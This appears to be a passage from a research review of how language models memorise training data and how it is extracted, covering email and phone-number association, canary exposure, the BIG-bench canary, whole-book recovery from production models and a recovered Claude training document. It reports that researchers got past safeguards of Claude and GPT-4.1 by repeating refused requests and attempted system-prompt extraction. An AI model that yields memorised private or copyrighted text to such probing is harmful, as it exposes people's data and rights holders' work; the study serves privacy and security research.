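The researchers who attacked ChatGPT in 2023 extracted phone numbers and email signatures but could not choose whose. To target a particular person, an attacker has to start from something already known, usually the person's name. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, therefore distinguish memorisation from association. They study discoverable memorisation, which is tested with text from the training data. A model can associate an email address with its owner if an attacker without access to that data can write a prompt that makes the model produce the address.

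### Email addresses from the Enron corpus

Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-Neo. The models' training data, The Pile, includes the Enron corpus, a collection of over 600,000 emails from employees of the former energy company. They took 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from this corpus. They gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that come before the address in the corpus, or a short prompt with only the owner's name. The model then wrote 100 tokens, and the first email address among them counted as its answer.

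| What the model received | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 preceding tokens | 0.90% | 3.03% | 5.47% |
| 100 preceding tokens | 0.86% | 4.57% | 7.60% |
| 200 preceding tokens | 1.11% | 5.53% | 8.80% |
| "the email address of [name] is" | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| "name: [name], email:" | 0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| "[name] [mailto:" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after the header of a quoted email | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.24% |

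With 200 tokens of the original text, the largest model produced 285 of the 3,238 addresses. With the prompt "the email address of [name] is", it produced one. Larger models did better with the original text, and longer context helped all but the smallest model, whose accuracy hardly changed.

One name-only prompt, which imitates the header that email programs insert above a quoted message, did much better than the others. With it, the largest model gave the correct address 40 times. Without the header, the same name followed by "[mailto:" produced no correct addresses. A model that had linked the address to the name should have done about equally well with both prompts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly continuing a memorised sequence, which the longer prompt matched more closely. They concede that this prompt strictly breaks their definition of association, because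 they had seen the header in the training data. The format is common, though, so an attacker might well have thought of it.

When prompted with original text, the models may have copied some addresses from the prompt. Email threads often repeat addresses, so the 200 tokens before an address can already contain it, and the paper does not mention removing such cases. The largest model was also more likely to recover addresses that occurred often. Those it recovered with 200 tokens of context had a median of 30 occurrences, compared with 6 for all the addresses tested.

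An attacker gains little from a model that has memorised addresses but can't associate them with names. If the training data are private, the attacker does not have the text that precedes the address. If the data are public, anyone who finds that text will also find the address right after it.

### Addresses that follow from a rule

Enron's addresses had the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, so a model can guess an employee's address from the name alone. Huang and colleagues therefore left out all Enron addresses. But other organisations have similar rules, and more than half of the addresses in the data followed an obvious pattern. The researchers listed 28 such patterns, such as an initial followed by the surname, and counted how many correct answers fitted none of them.

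They also wrote a simple program that guessed addresses from the patterns, and compared it with the models on prompts that gave the domain (the part of the address after the @ sign). Some prompts also gave the names and addresses of up to five other people at the same domain, and the program picked the most frequent pattern among them.

| Other people's addresses in the prompt | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pattern program |
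|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.55% | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| One | 30.17% | 30.54% | 42.90% |
| Two | 33.51% | 35.73% | 45.46% |
| Five | 35.05% | 37.06% | 46.85% |

The program had no information about the people in the corpus, yet it beat the larger model in every row. The smaller model did slightly better than the program only when the prompt contained no other addresses. Of the larger model's 1,200 correct answers with five examples, all but 17 fitted at least one of the patterns. These success rates are the highest in the study, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation than the 1.24 per cent for the header prompt, where the model had to supply the domain as well.

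Even without the domain, a model can sometimes guess an address correctly, because many people use the same few email providers. To account for this, Huang and colleagues gave the largest model the header prompt for an equal number of addresses that did not occur in the training data. It got about six of these right (0.19 per cent), compared with 40 (1.24 per cent) of the addresses that did occur there.

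The matched comparison suggests that the model guessed only about six of the 40 addresses. Four addresses fitted no pattern, but that count is only a minimum for memorisation, because an address can follow a pattern and still come from memory. The comparison is approximate, because the two sets of addresses may differ in other ways, such as how common their domains are.

Phone numbers allow a stricter test because they can't be worked out from a name. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) prepared 3,113 pairs of names and phone numbers and 3,294 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. ChatGPT matched the phone numbers to their owners, so some pairs may be wrong. If a model had learned the true owner of a wrongly matched number, the test would count its correct answer as a failure.

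Huang and colleagues considered GPT-Neo relatively safe because an attacker could rarely get a chosen person's address from it, but they warned that larger models might be better at association. Accuracy generally rose with model size, and the largest model they tested had 2.7 billion parameters, so the low figures may not apply to today's much larger models.

### Associations that work in only one direction

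A model that has learned an association may still fail a probe that reverses its order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not supply A when given B.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could already know or guess a pair. They fine-tuned a model on sentences about these people. In some sentences the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In others, about different people, the description came first. When the researchers later gave the model the second half of a sentence, it was no more likely to produce the correct first half than random words.

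A model learns to predict only what comes next, so a sentence that puts the name before the description trains it to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation by comparing Meta's Llama, which predicts each token only from the text before it, with GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in a text. On one reversal task, Llama was 0 per cent accurate and GLM about 80 per cent. A fine-tuning method designed to reduce the problem raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. That improvement is better evidence that the training method matters than the comparison with GLM, because the two models also differ in other ways.

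More training data does not solve the reversal curse by itself. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to occur very often and most to occur rarely. A famous fact will appear in both orders somewhere on the web, but a rare one may appear in only one, however much text the developers collect. They propose training the model on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order.

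Most people's contact details are rare facts of this kind. If the training data contain a list with each phone number before its owner's name, a model might complete the name from the number but not the number from the name. A tester who prompted only with the name would wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the pair. The reversal curse does not explain the poor results for email addresses, though, because Huang and colleagues' prompts put the name first, as the email headers do.

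### Planted strings

When researchers plant their own random text in the training data, they know exactly what that text is, and the model can't derive it from a general rule. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call such planted text a canary. In one experiment, they added a single sentence containing a nine-digit social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model on it to predict text one character at a time. Given the first two to four digits, the model completed the number, even though its roughly 600,000 parameters were too few to store the whole dataset.

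Checking only a model's output can miss weaker memorisation, but the canary's probability by itself is weak evidence of memorisation. Any good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the canary's probability with those of other strings of the same form that they could have planted but did not.

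In another test, they planted "The random number is 281265017" and calculated the probability of that sentence with every possible nine-digit number. They report the results as log-perplexity, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so lower values mean more likely strings. The planted number had the lowest value, 14.63, or a probability of about 1 in 25,000. A blind guess would have a 1 in a billion chance of being right. The next most likely number differed from the planted one by a single digit and had a value of 18.56, making it about 15 times less likely.

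### Measuring exposure

Carlini and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called exposure. Suppose that a canary contains one of N equally likely random values. Someone without the model, trying the values in random order, would need about N/2 guesses on average to find the right one. With the model, they could sort all the values by probability and try the most likely first. The number of guesses would then equal the rank of the true value in that list. The model reduces the work by a factor of

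(N / 2) / rank

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂ N − log₂ rank − 1. The researchers dropped the constant to get a simpler formula:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

For a nine-digit number, N is a billion and log₂ N is about 29.9. Each halving of the rank adds one bit of exposure.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance that an unseen number ranks at least as high |
|---|---|---|
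| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column shows why exposure is useful as evidence. If a model has never seen the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least e bits is about 2^(−e). *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) calculates that random guessing would give a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, with a quarter of the canaries reaching 2 or more. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, interprets an exposure of 0 as no memorisation. Strictly, 0 means that the canary ranked last, which is as unlikely by chance as ranking first.

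The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible strings, so exposures from different tests aren't directly comparable. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer security teams, planted 20 technical identifiers, such as network addresses, ten times each among 3,000 real records. It ranked each identifier against 100 variants of the same form, such as other addresses in the same part of the network. A model that had learned only the usual form of an address should not consistently rank planted addresses above their variants, so the test avoids the problem that Huang and colleagues faced with company email addresses.

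With only 100 variants, however, the highest possible exposure is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. An identifier the model had never seen would rank first about once in 101 tests. With 20 such identifiers, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one ranks first, so a single top rank would be weak evidence of memorisation.

Calculating the probability of every possible string soon becomes impractical, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the log-perplexities of a random sample of strings. For the nine-digit numbers, the curve matched the actual distribution very closely. Exposure estimated this way can exceed the theoretical maximum, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead of the rest.

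Even when a canary ranks first, the model may not output it. In the nine-digit example, the digit most likely to follow "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2. Greedy decoding would therefore have got the first digit wrong, even though the complete planted number was more likely than any other. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports exposure and actual recovery separately for this reason. Exposure can detect memorisation that ordinary prompting misses, but measuring it requires planting the canary before training and having access to the model's probabilities afterwards, so it is mainly useful to developers and to researchers who train their own models.

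### Canaries in a commercial product

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google system that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. It was trained on the emails of millions of users, so it could in principle have suggested one user's private words to another. The researchers planted random word sequences (canaries) between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on more than a billion sequences. Canaries planted only a few times showed no measurable memorisation. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits, and the researchers could not recover the canary with their extraction methods.

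A small translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences gave very different results. A pair planted once was already about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four insertions the model had memorised it completely. Smart Compose's developers trained it on far more text and made fewer passes through the dataset, so each canary came up fewer times in training. The number of copies alone therefore does not predict whether a model will memorise a string.

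How much a model memorises also depends on how it is trained. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary of eight random words five times in text from Wikipedia and trained many versions of one model with different settings. The most accurate version memorised the canary well enough for it to be extracted, but others that were nearly as accurate memorised it much less. Memorisation can also begin before a model has trained for too long. In a test on a small part of the financial news, exposure peaked in the same training round as the model's best predictions of new text.

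### The BIG-bench canary

Outsiders normally can't plant a string in a commercial model's training data and then train the model on it, but people who create a benchmark (a set of test questions for models) can publish a random string with their questions. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), each task in BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, contains such a string, which lets testers check whether a model was trained on the evaluation data. Developers can also search for the string and remove the files that contain it before training. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if developers know about the string and choose to act on it.

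The identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. In the usual format for random identifiers, six of these bits are fixed and 122 are random, so the chance of guessing the identifier is about 2 in 10³⁷. Even if a tester supplied the first half, about 60 random bits would remain, and the chance of guessing them would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸. A single correct answer is therefore enough to show memorisation, provided that the string was not in the prompt and the model did not look it up.

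*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reported in late 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the string. A follow-up on the same forum, *reasons to care about canary strings*, added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and listed three earlier models in which the string had appeared: OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither post covers the models released in 2026.

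These are informal reports, and the main doubt is whether a model found the string on the web. Someone testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B first used Meta's own website, which ran a web search before answering, so a correct reply would not have shown that the model had memorised the string. The tester then used another service, which they believed had no search function. They asked the model what a canary string was, whether it knew the BIG-bench one, and what the value of that string was, and the model gave the correct string.

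The same tester tried OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which at first gave a made-up value. The model described a nonexistent benchmark when the question spelled the name "BIG-BENCH", but usually recognised the real one when the name was spelled correctly, as "BIG-bench". Because a wrong answer may be due to the question's wording, it is weak evidence that the string was missing from the training data.

### What the string shows about the benchmark

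The first of the two posts infers from Gemini's answer that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. A correct answer does not establish this, because the string also appears outside the benchmark's files, and a model could learn it there without seeing any BIG-bench questions. Some writers include the string in blog posts about AI evaluation so that developers will filter out those posts too, and other benchmarks include it in their own longer canaries.

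Google's filtering method makes this a realistic possibility. According to the follow-up post, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter out pages with canary strings. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Google searches for the content of the evaluations instead. A page that quotes the string but none of the evaluation questions would pass such a filter.

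A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that Google's method is the stronger of the two because it also catches copies of questions that have lost their canary. The follow-up calls it weaker because text related to a benchmark can remain in the data if it doesn't contain a question that the filter recognises. The methods catch different pages, so a developer who wanted to exclude as much as possible would use both.

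The Claude results are harder to explain. The follow-up says that Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that it filters its training data by canary strings, yet Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces one. The filter might have missed copies of the string, or it might not have covered all the data. The model's answer isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Researchers already knew in 2023, from separate evidence, that BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data despite the canary. But even when the files were in the data, a model's ability to reproduce the string is weak evidence that it memorised any particular question. The string occurs in every task, so a model may see it hundreds of times and memorise it, while each question may occur only once.

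To show that a benchmark leaked, a tester has to check whether a model reproduces the questions themselves, because a capable model can work out a correct answer without having seen it. It is much less likely to reproduce the exact wording of a long question and its reference answer. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 benchmarks this way in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the input. When the researchers gave no credit for these examples, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed.

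A model's training data may contain a benchmark even if the model can't produce the canary string. People often copy test questions to other websites without the canary, and a developer who wanted higher scores could delete it and keep the questions. A model trained on such copies could memorise the answers without ever seeing the canary.

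## Recovering long documents from a short cue

The BIG-bench canary has 32 digits, and the longest sequence from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters. Production models have since reproduced much longer passages of their training text. Ahmed and colleagues started from the first lines of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and recovered nearly the whole novel, about 80,000 words.

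### Continuing a book from its opening

Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright. For each book, they gave the model the beginning of the first sentence or two and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini and Grok complied, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

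An attempt passed this first step if the response reproduced at least 60 per cent of the rest of the snippet in one unbroken run of words. The researchers then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, its output indicated that the book had ended, or they reached a limit on requests.

The researchers supplied only the opening of the book. Each request also included what the model had already written, so a correctly reproduced chapter served as a cue for the next one, while an early mistake made the cue worse. In most runs, the output matched at least part of the first chapter, but it often departed from the book after that.

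### Near-verbatim recall

Hardly any output this long will match a book word for word, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates small differences without counting chance matches. They first removed differences in capitals, quotation mark styles and dash styles. A program then found the longest run of identical words in the book and the output, and repeated the search on the text before and after that run.

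The program joined neighbouring runs if no more than two words separated them, and discarded anything still shorter than 20 words. Next, it joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discarded any result below 100 words. At both stages, the gap had to be about the same length in the book and in the output. The final score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

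Suppose the output shares runs of 60 and 50 words with the book, separated by five words that differ. The two runs form one block of 110 words, because the differing words aren't counted. If the second run had only 35 words, the block would have 95 words and be too short to count.

A hundred words are about 130 to 140 tokens, far more than the 50 tokens the standard test requires. The measure also counts each part of the book only once and ignores passages that appear in the wrong order. It therefore tends to underestimate how much of the book the output contains.

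For the first Harry Potter book, the results were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost of these requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

A more detailed table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures for this book: 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

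### Other books and controls

Most other books yielded much less. Of the 45 runs in the detailed table, 34 recovered no more than 10 per cent of the book.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | no result |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
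| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Even these figures are probably higher than they would be for an average book, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily. But a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Claude's 5.6 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* is about 16,500 words.

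Recall doesn't measure how much of the output comes from the book. Claude's version of the Harry Potter novel contained few words that didn't match. For *The Hobbit*, it wrote about 167,000 words, of which only 67,000 counted as matching. Some of the rest may be passages from the book that were repeated or out of order, but a reader without the book could not tell which parts to trust.

Much of the generated text that did not match the original wording still followed the story. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters in the right scene, including the pale shape moving among the trees. Ahmed and colleagues did not count such passages as extraction because the wording was mostly different. A model may have learned a plot from summaries and reviews without memorising the novel's text.

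The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, months after the training data of all four models ended. No model passed the first step, as expected. But this was only one book, and because the procedure stopped there, the control never tested the recall measure. The argument for memorisation rests mainly on the length of the matches, since no model could write thousands of words of an existing novel by chance.

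All four models also failed the first step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. The book may well have been in their training data, since it is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that some developers have used.

### Why the figures are not a ranking

The percentages come from particular runs and don't show which model has memorised most. The researchers adjusted response length and other settings separately for each model, and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. With Gemini, two settings that discourage repetition made a large difference, and the combination that worked best for Harry Potter wasn't always the best for other books.

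GPT-4.1's figures are low mainly because it refused requests, usually at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated refused requests. The model sometimes complied after refusing the same request several times. They also obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's web application, but could not reliably do so through the developer interface.

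Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning and book recall

If refusals hide memorised text, removing them should reveal more of it. Fine-tuning had already made ChatGPT return shorter passages of its training data. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 would return whole books, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

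The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarised every excerpt in about half its length, keeping the sentences in order. They then fine-tuned each model to turn such summaries back into the original text, and tested it on books left out of the fine-tuning. For 51 of these test books, they fine-tuned the model only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

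For each excerpt, they generated 100 outputs and searched the entire book for runs of at least five matching words. They ignored five-word sequences that the summary already contained. Their main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of the book's words that fall within the remaining runs.

Average coverage was 48.5 per cent after fine-tuning on Murakami and 35.2 per cent when the fine-tuning and test books were by the same author. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4 per cent. The study's headline claim is that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book.

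Cooper disputed this claim in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026). Cooper had co-written the study by Ahmed and colleagues, and decided to respond publicly after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the fine-tuning results in copyright cases.

One objection is that the matches can be too short to show memorisation. Claims of extraction usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, while a phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily appear in two unrelated books. The procedure also makes such coincidences more likely, because it generates 100 outputs per excerpt, which together are about 100 times the length of the book. A single match is then counted everywhere the phrase occurs in the book.

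Cooper also argues that the summaries can give away the answer. In his invented example, the model reads in a summary that Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh. It then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. The filter keeps the match because this sentence shares no run of five words with the summary, although the model could have written it from the summary alone.

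### What the match lengths show

Cooper criticised the study for not reporting how long the matches were. Another version of it does, and the figures largely support his objection.

| Length of the matching run | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on Murakami | Share of covered words, fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
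| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

In the Murakami tests, coverage averaged 48.5 per cent, and 5.6 per cent of that is about 2.7 per cent of a book. The equivalent figure in the same-author tests is about 0.6 per cent. The average book therefore yielded little text by a standard close to the usual one.

GPT-4o reproduced large parts of a few books: 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of an essay by Joan Didion. Cooper accepts long runs like this one as genuine extraction, and a summary of the essay could not have supplied the exact wording.

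Liu and colleagues give two further arguments against leakage from the summaries. Summaries that shared more wording with an excerpt did not produce longer matches (all correlations were between −0.09 and 0.09). Also, 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. However, both arguments concern the longer matches, and most of the coverage consists of short ones.

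The version with the match lengths also includes a test for coincidence. The researchers compared fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1 per cent, which roughly indicates how many matches come from common phrases. The comparison doesn't address the leakage problem, because a summary of one novel does not contain the names and events of another.

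Another experiment used simple machine-generated stories for fine-tuning instead of real books. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues take the lack of long matches as evidence that the task of expanding summaries does not by itself cause extraction. Cooper replies that 19.4 per cent coverage can't be treated as negligible in a control experiment if the same figure is treated elsewhere as recovery of a fifth of a memorised book.

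The most useful control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. Any coverage of those books would have to come from common phrases, the summaries or the model's skill at imitation. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unknown how much of the average coverage reflects memorisation.

### Where the models got the books

Liu and colleagues also investigated whether the models had learned the text from complete books or from web excerpts. They searched two collections of web text for the longest matches from each book. About 90 per cent of the matches longer than 150 words were missing from both collections, but only about 13 per cent were missing when they ignored capitals and punctuation.

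Most of the long passages were therefore available on the web in almost the same form, which weakens the argument that the models must have been trained on the books themselves. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. This shows that developers could have obtained the complete texts, but not that these three companies used them.

The practical risk is smaller than the headline suggests. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. Someone would also need the book itself, both to write the summaries and to pick out the matching fragments and put them in order. The summaries together are about half as long as the book, so they are a much fuller cue than the opening lines Ahmed and colleagues used.

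### Song lyrics as evidence in court

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. The evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics included their answers to simple prompts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics in the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed the ruling.

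If a model accurately reproduces a long passage of lyrics after a simple request, without searching the web, it must have learned them in training. But lyrics, like the text of "The Raven", often appear on many websites, so this is little evidence about rarer texts.

Courts elsewhere have considered different evidence. In two American cases decided in 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In England, the High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed that decision.

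### Claude's character guidelines

Richard Weiss recovered a document from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, but unlike the book researchers and the Munich court, he had no published original to compare it with. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss was trying to obtain the model's system prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's first message. Some responses included a section he had not expected, called "soul_overview".

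Language models often invent such sections, and Weiss at first thought this might be another example. He had the model generate the response ten more times, and the only difference he found was one missing remark in brackets. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens that describes the character and values Claude is meant to have.

Agreement between samples is useful evidence because an invented text can usually continue in many ways. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and the model draws each one at random according to its probability. For an even chance that ten new samples all repeat the passage exactly, the average probability per token must be

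0.5^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99993

For samples to match with only a few small differences, the model would have to assign very high probabilities to the text, which it rarely does when it is making the text up.

Ten identical outputs would show very little if they came from greedy decoding. Agreement is more convincing if the outputs are sampled randomly or come from differently worded prompts.

Samples would also match each other if the model were copying the document from a hidden system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that the text was not in the system prompt. The lengths he gives support this. The system prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 has at most about 3,500 tokens, a quarter of the length of the document Weiss recovered.

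However, samples that agree can still contain errors. If the model has learned a wrong word, it may repeat the mistake in every sample. A tester can remove random errors by comparing samples, but needs the original to find the errors they share.

According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that the recovered text was "based on a real document" that the company had used to train the model. She also said that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful. Her statement is the strongest evidence in this case because only Anthropic had the original, but it does not establish that every passage in Weiss's version is accurate.

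On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a document of over 35,000 tokens that it calls Claude's constitution. Willison describes it as the full, official version of what Weiss had found. It is about two and a half times as long as the recovered text. The model may have left parts out, or Anthropic may have expanded the document after training Opus 4.5, so a sentence that appears only in the published version was not necessarily in the text the model was trained on.

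The case also shows that a model can memorise text from the later stages of its training. A search of public web collections, like the one used to check ChatGPT's outputs in 2023, could not have confirmed the recovered text, because Anthropic had never published the document.

### Chat markers as the only cue

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, look for post-training data, which developers use after pre-training to teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems or behave safely. Their prompts contain little more than the special tokens that mark the start of a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, such as a maths problem, and may go on to write the answer.

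The cue resembles the beginning-of-sequence token in the GPT-2 attack of 2020. Conversations in the post-training data normally start with the same markers, so a model given only these markers tends to produce the kind of text that followed them in training. The developers of some open models have published their post-training data, so the researchers could compare the outputs with it.

They argue that matching strings of words is the wrong way to test whether a model has reproduced its training data. Suppose a training example asks how many apples Tom has if he starts with 7 and buys 5, and the model writes the same problem about Anna, who starts with 8 pears and buys 6. A test for long runs of identical words would find no match, although the two problems have the same structure and could teach a model the same skill.

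The researchers therefore compared embeddings of whole texts, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Embeddings are often compared by direction, as in the search for under-trained tokens. The score is 1 when two embeddings have the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. The researchers conservatively estimate that approximate string matching would have found only about a tenth of the data they consider extractable.

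That estimate depends on what counts as extraction. Post-training collections contain many problems of the same type, so a model that has learned the type can write a new problem that closely resembles one of them. A larger collection makes a close match more likely. A high similarity score therefore can't show whether the model wrote a new problem or reproduced a particular example with changes.

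Researchers could also compare the model's outputs with its training examples and with matched examples that the developers held back from training. If the outputs were closer to the training examples, that would be evidence of memorisation, even without an exact match.

Whether a model recalled a problem or generated a new one matters less to someone who wants to copy the model's abilities, because a new problem of the right kind can be as useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a base model on the data they had extracted, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. This shows that the outputs are valuable as training data, but not that the original model recalled them.

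## How to tell memory from prediction

A chatbot that repeats a text on request may be copying its prompt, as the *Star Trek* example showed. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested such requests on a larger scale with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an assistant whose training data are public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from those data and told it to repeat them exactly. The model reproduced 70.1 per cent of these openings exactly. It did the same for 70.6 per cent of openings from 3,000 entries that postdate its training data, so the first result does not show that it had memorised the entries it was trained on.

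With samples of this size, chance could move either figure by more than a percentage point, so the model copied seen and unseen text equally well. Anyone can spot the fault in this test by reading the prompt. The comparison with unseen text is more useful in tests where the fault is harder to see.

### A search for short prompts

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a test based on the length of the prompt. A program searches for any string of tokens, however meaningless, that makes the model output a chosen text. The text counts as memorised if this ratio is greater than 1:

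length of the text in tokens / length of the prompt in tokens

The idea is that a short prompt can't hold all the information in a longer text, so the rest must come from the model.

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2's training data ended. He said that people may imagine the worst possible scenario but then have to do something about it. The search found a 22-token prompt for these 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05, so the remark also counts as memorised.

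The Brunson prompt contains "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario" among meaningless fragments, and all of these words come from the remark. The search allows this. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it shares with the text. If the penalty were one token, a single shared token would lower Brunson's ratio to 1, and the remark would fail the test. Gretzky's result would not change, because that prompt shares no words with his line.

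Cooper and colleagues had to alter the test to get these results. The published program accepts a prompt if every correct token would be the model's first choice, given the correct tokens before it. In 11 of 16 runs, the model did not write out the text from an accepted prompt, because tiny numerical differences changed one of its choices. The researchers instead required an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 90 per cent per token. A 23-token remark can meet that requirement with a probability of only 9 per cent for the whole text.

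Strictly, the Brunson result is a counterexample to the altered test, but one success is enough to show that passing this test does not establish memorisation. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, though this procedure can't show that it did.

### Text removed from the training data

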